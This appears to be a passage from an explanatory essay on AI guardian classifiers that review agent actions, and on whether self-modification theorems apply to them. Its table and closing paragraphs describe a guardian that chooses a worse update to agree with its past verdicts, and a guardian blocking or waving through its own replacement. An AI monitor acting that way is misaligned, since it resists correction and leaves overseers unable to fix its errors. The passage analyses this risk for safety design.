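Most guardians are classifiers that don't predict what their later versions will do and have no preferences about it. The reviewer in Codex can run checks before it answers, so it plans a little, but only within one review. Training does not give such a guardian a reason to protect its standard. If engineers retrain it on wrong approvals, it will learn to repeat them.

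Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning program can change its behaviour while following one unchanged rule for responding to experience. A guardian built to learn from its decision log could therefore drift a long way without making any choice that their theorem covers.

| Result | What it requires | Does it apply to a classifier that only returns verdicts? |
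|---|---|---|
| Goal preservation | An agent that predicts its future and rates it by its present goals | No |
| Safe self-modification | Such an agent, with perfect choices and knowledge of what each modification does | No |
| Exponential loss | An agent that discounts the future and chooses its own successors | No, although its errors can grow through its labels |
| Löbian obstacle | A system that must prove its successor's proofs sound | No, because it proves nothing |
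| Resistance to correction | A planning agent, or authority over updates | Only if the firm gives it that authority |

The last row matters because a classifier can block a correction without having any goals. Suppose the firm let its guardian choose the update that agreed most often with its own past verdicts on the first month's 10,000 requests. A perfect update would reject the 20 forbidden requests that the guardian approved and approve the 98 legitimate ones that it refused, so it would disagree with 118 verdicts. An update that approved another 30 forbidden requests but changed no other verdicts would disagree with only 30, so the guardian would choose it.

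A firm might accidentally let its guardian judge its own updates. If an engineer asks a coding agent to install a new version of the guardian, the old version may review the installation command. It could block the command because its policy forbids changes to security software, or approve a harmful update because the command looks routine. The software that connects the agent to the guardian should send any such command to a person instead.
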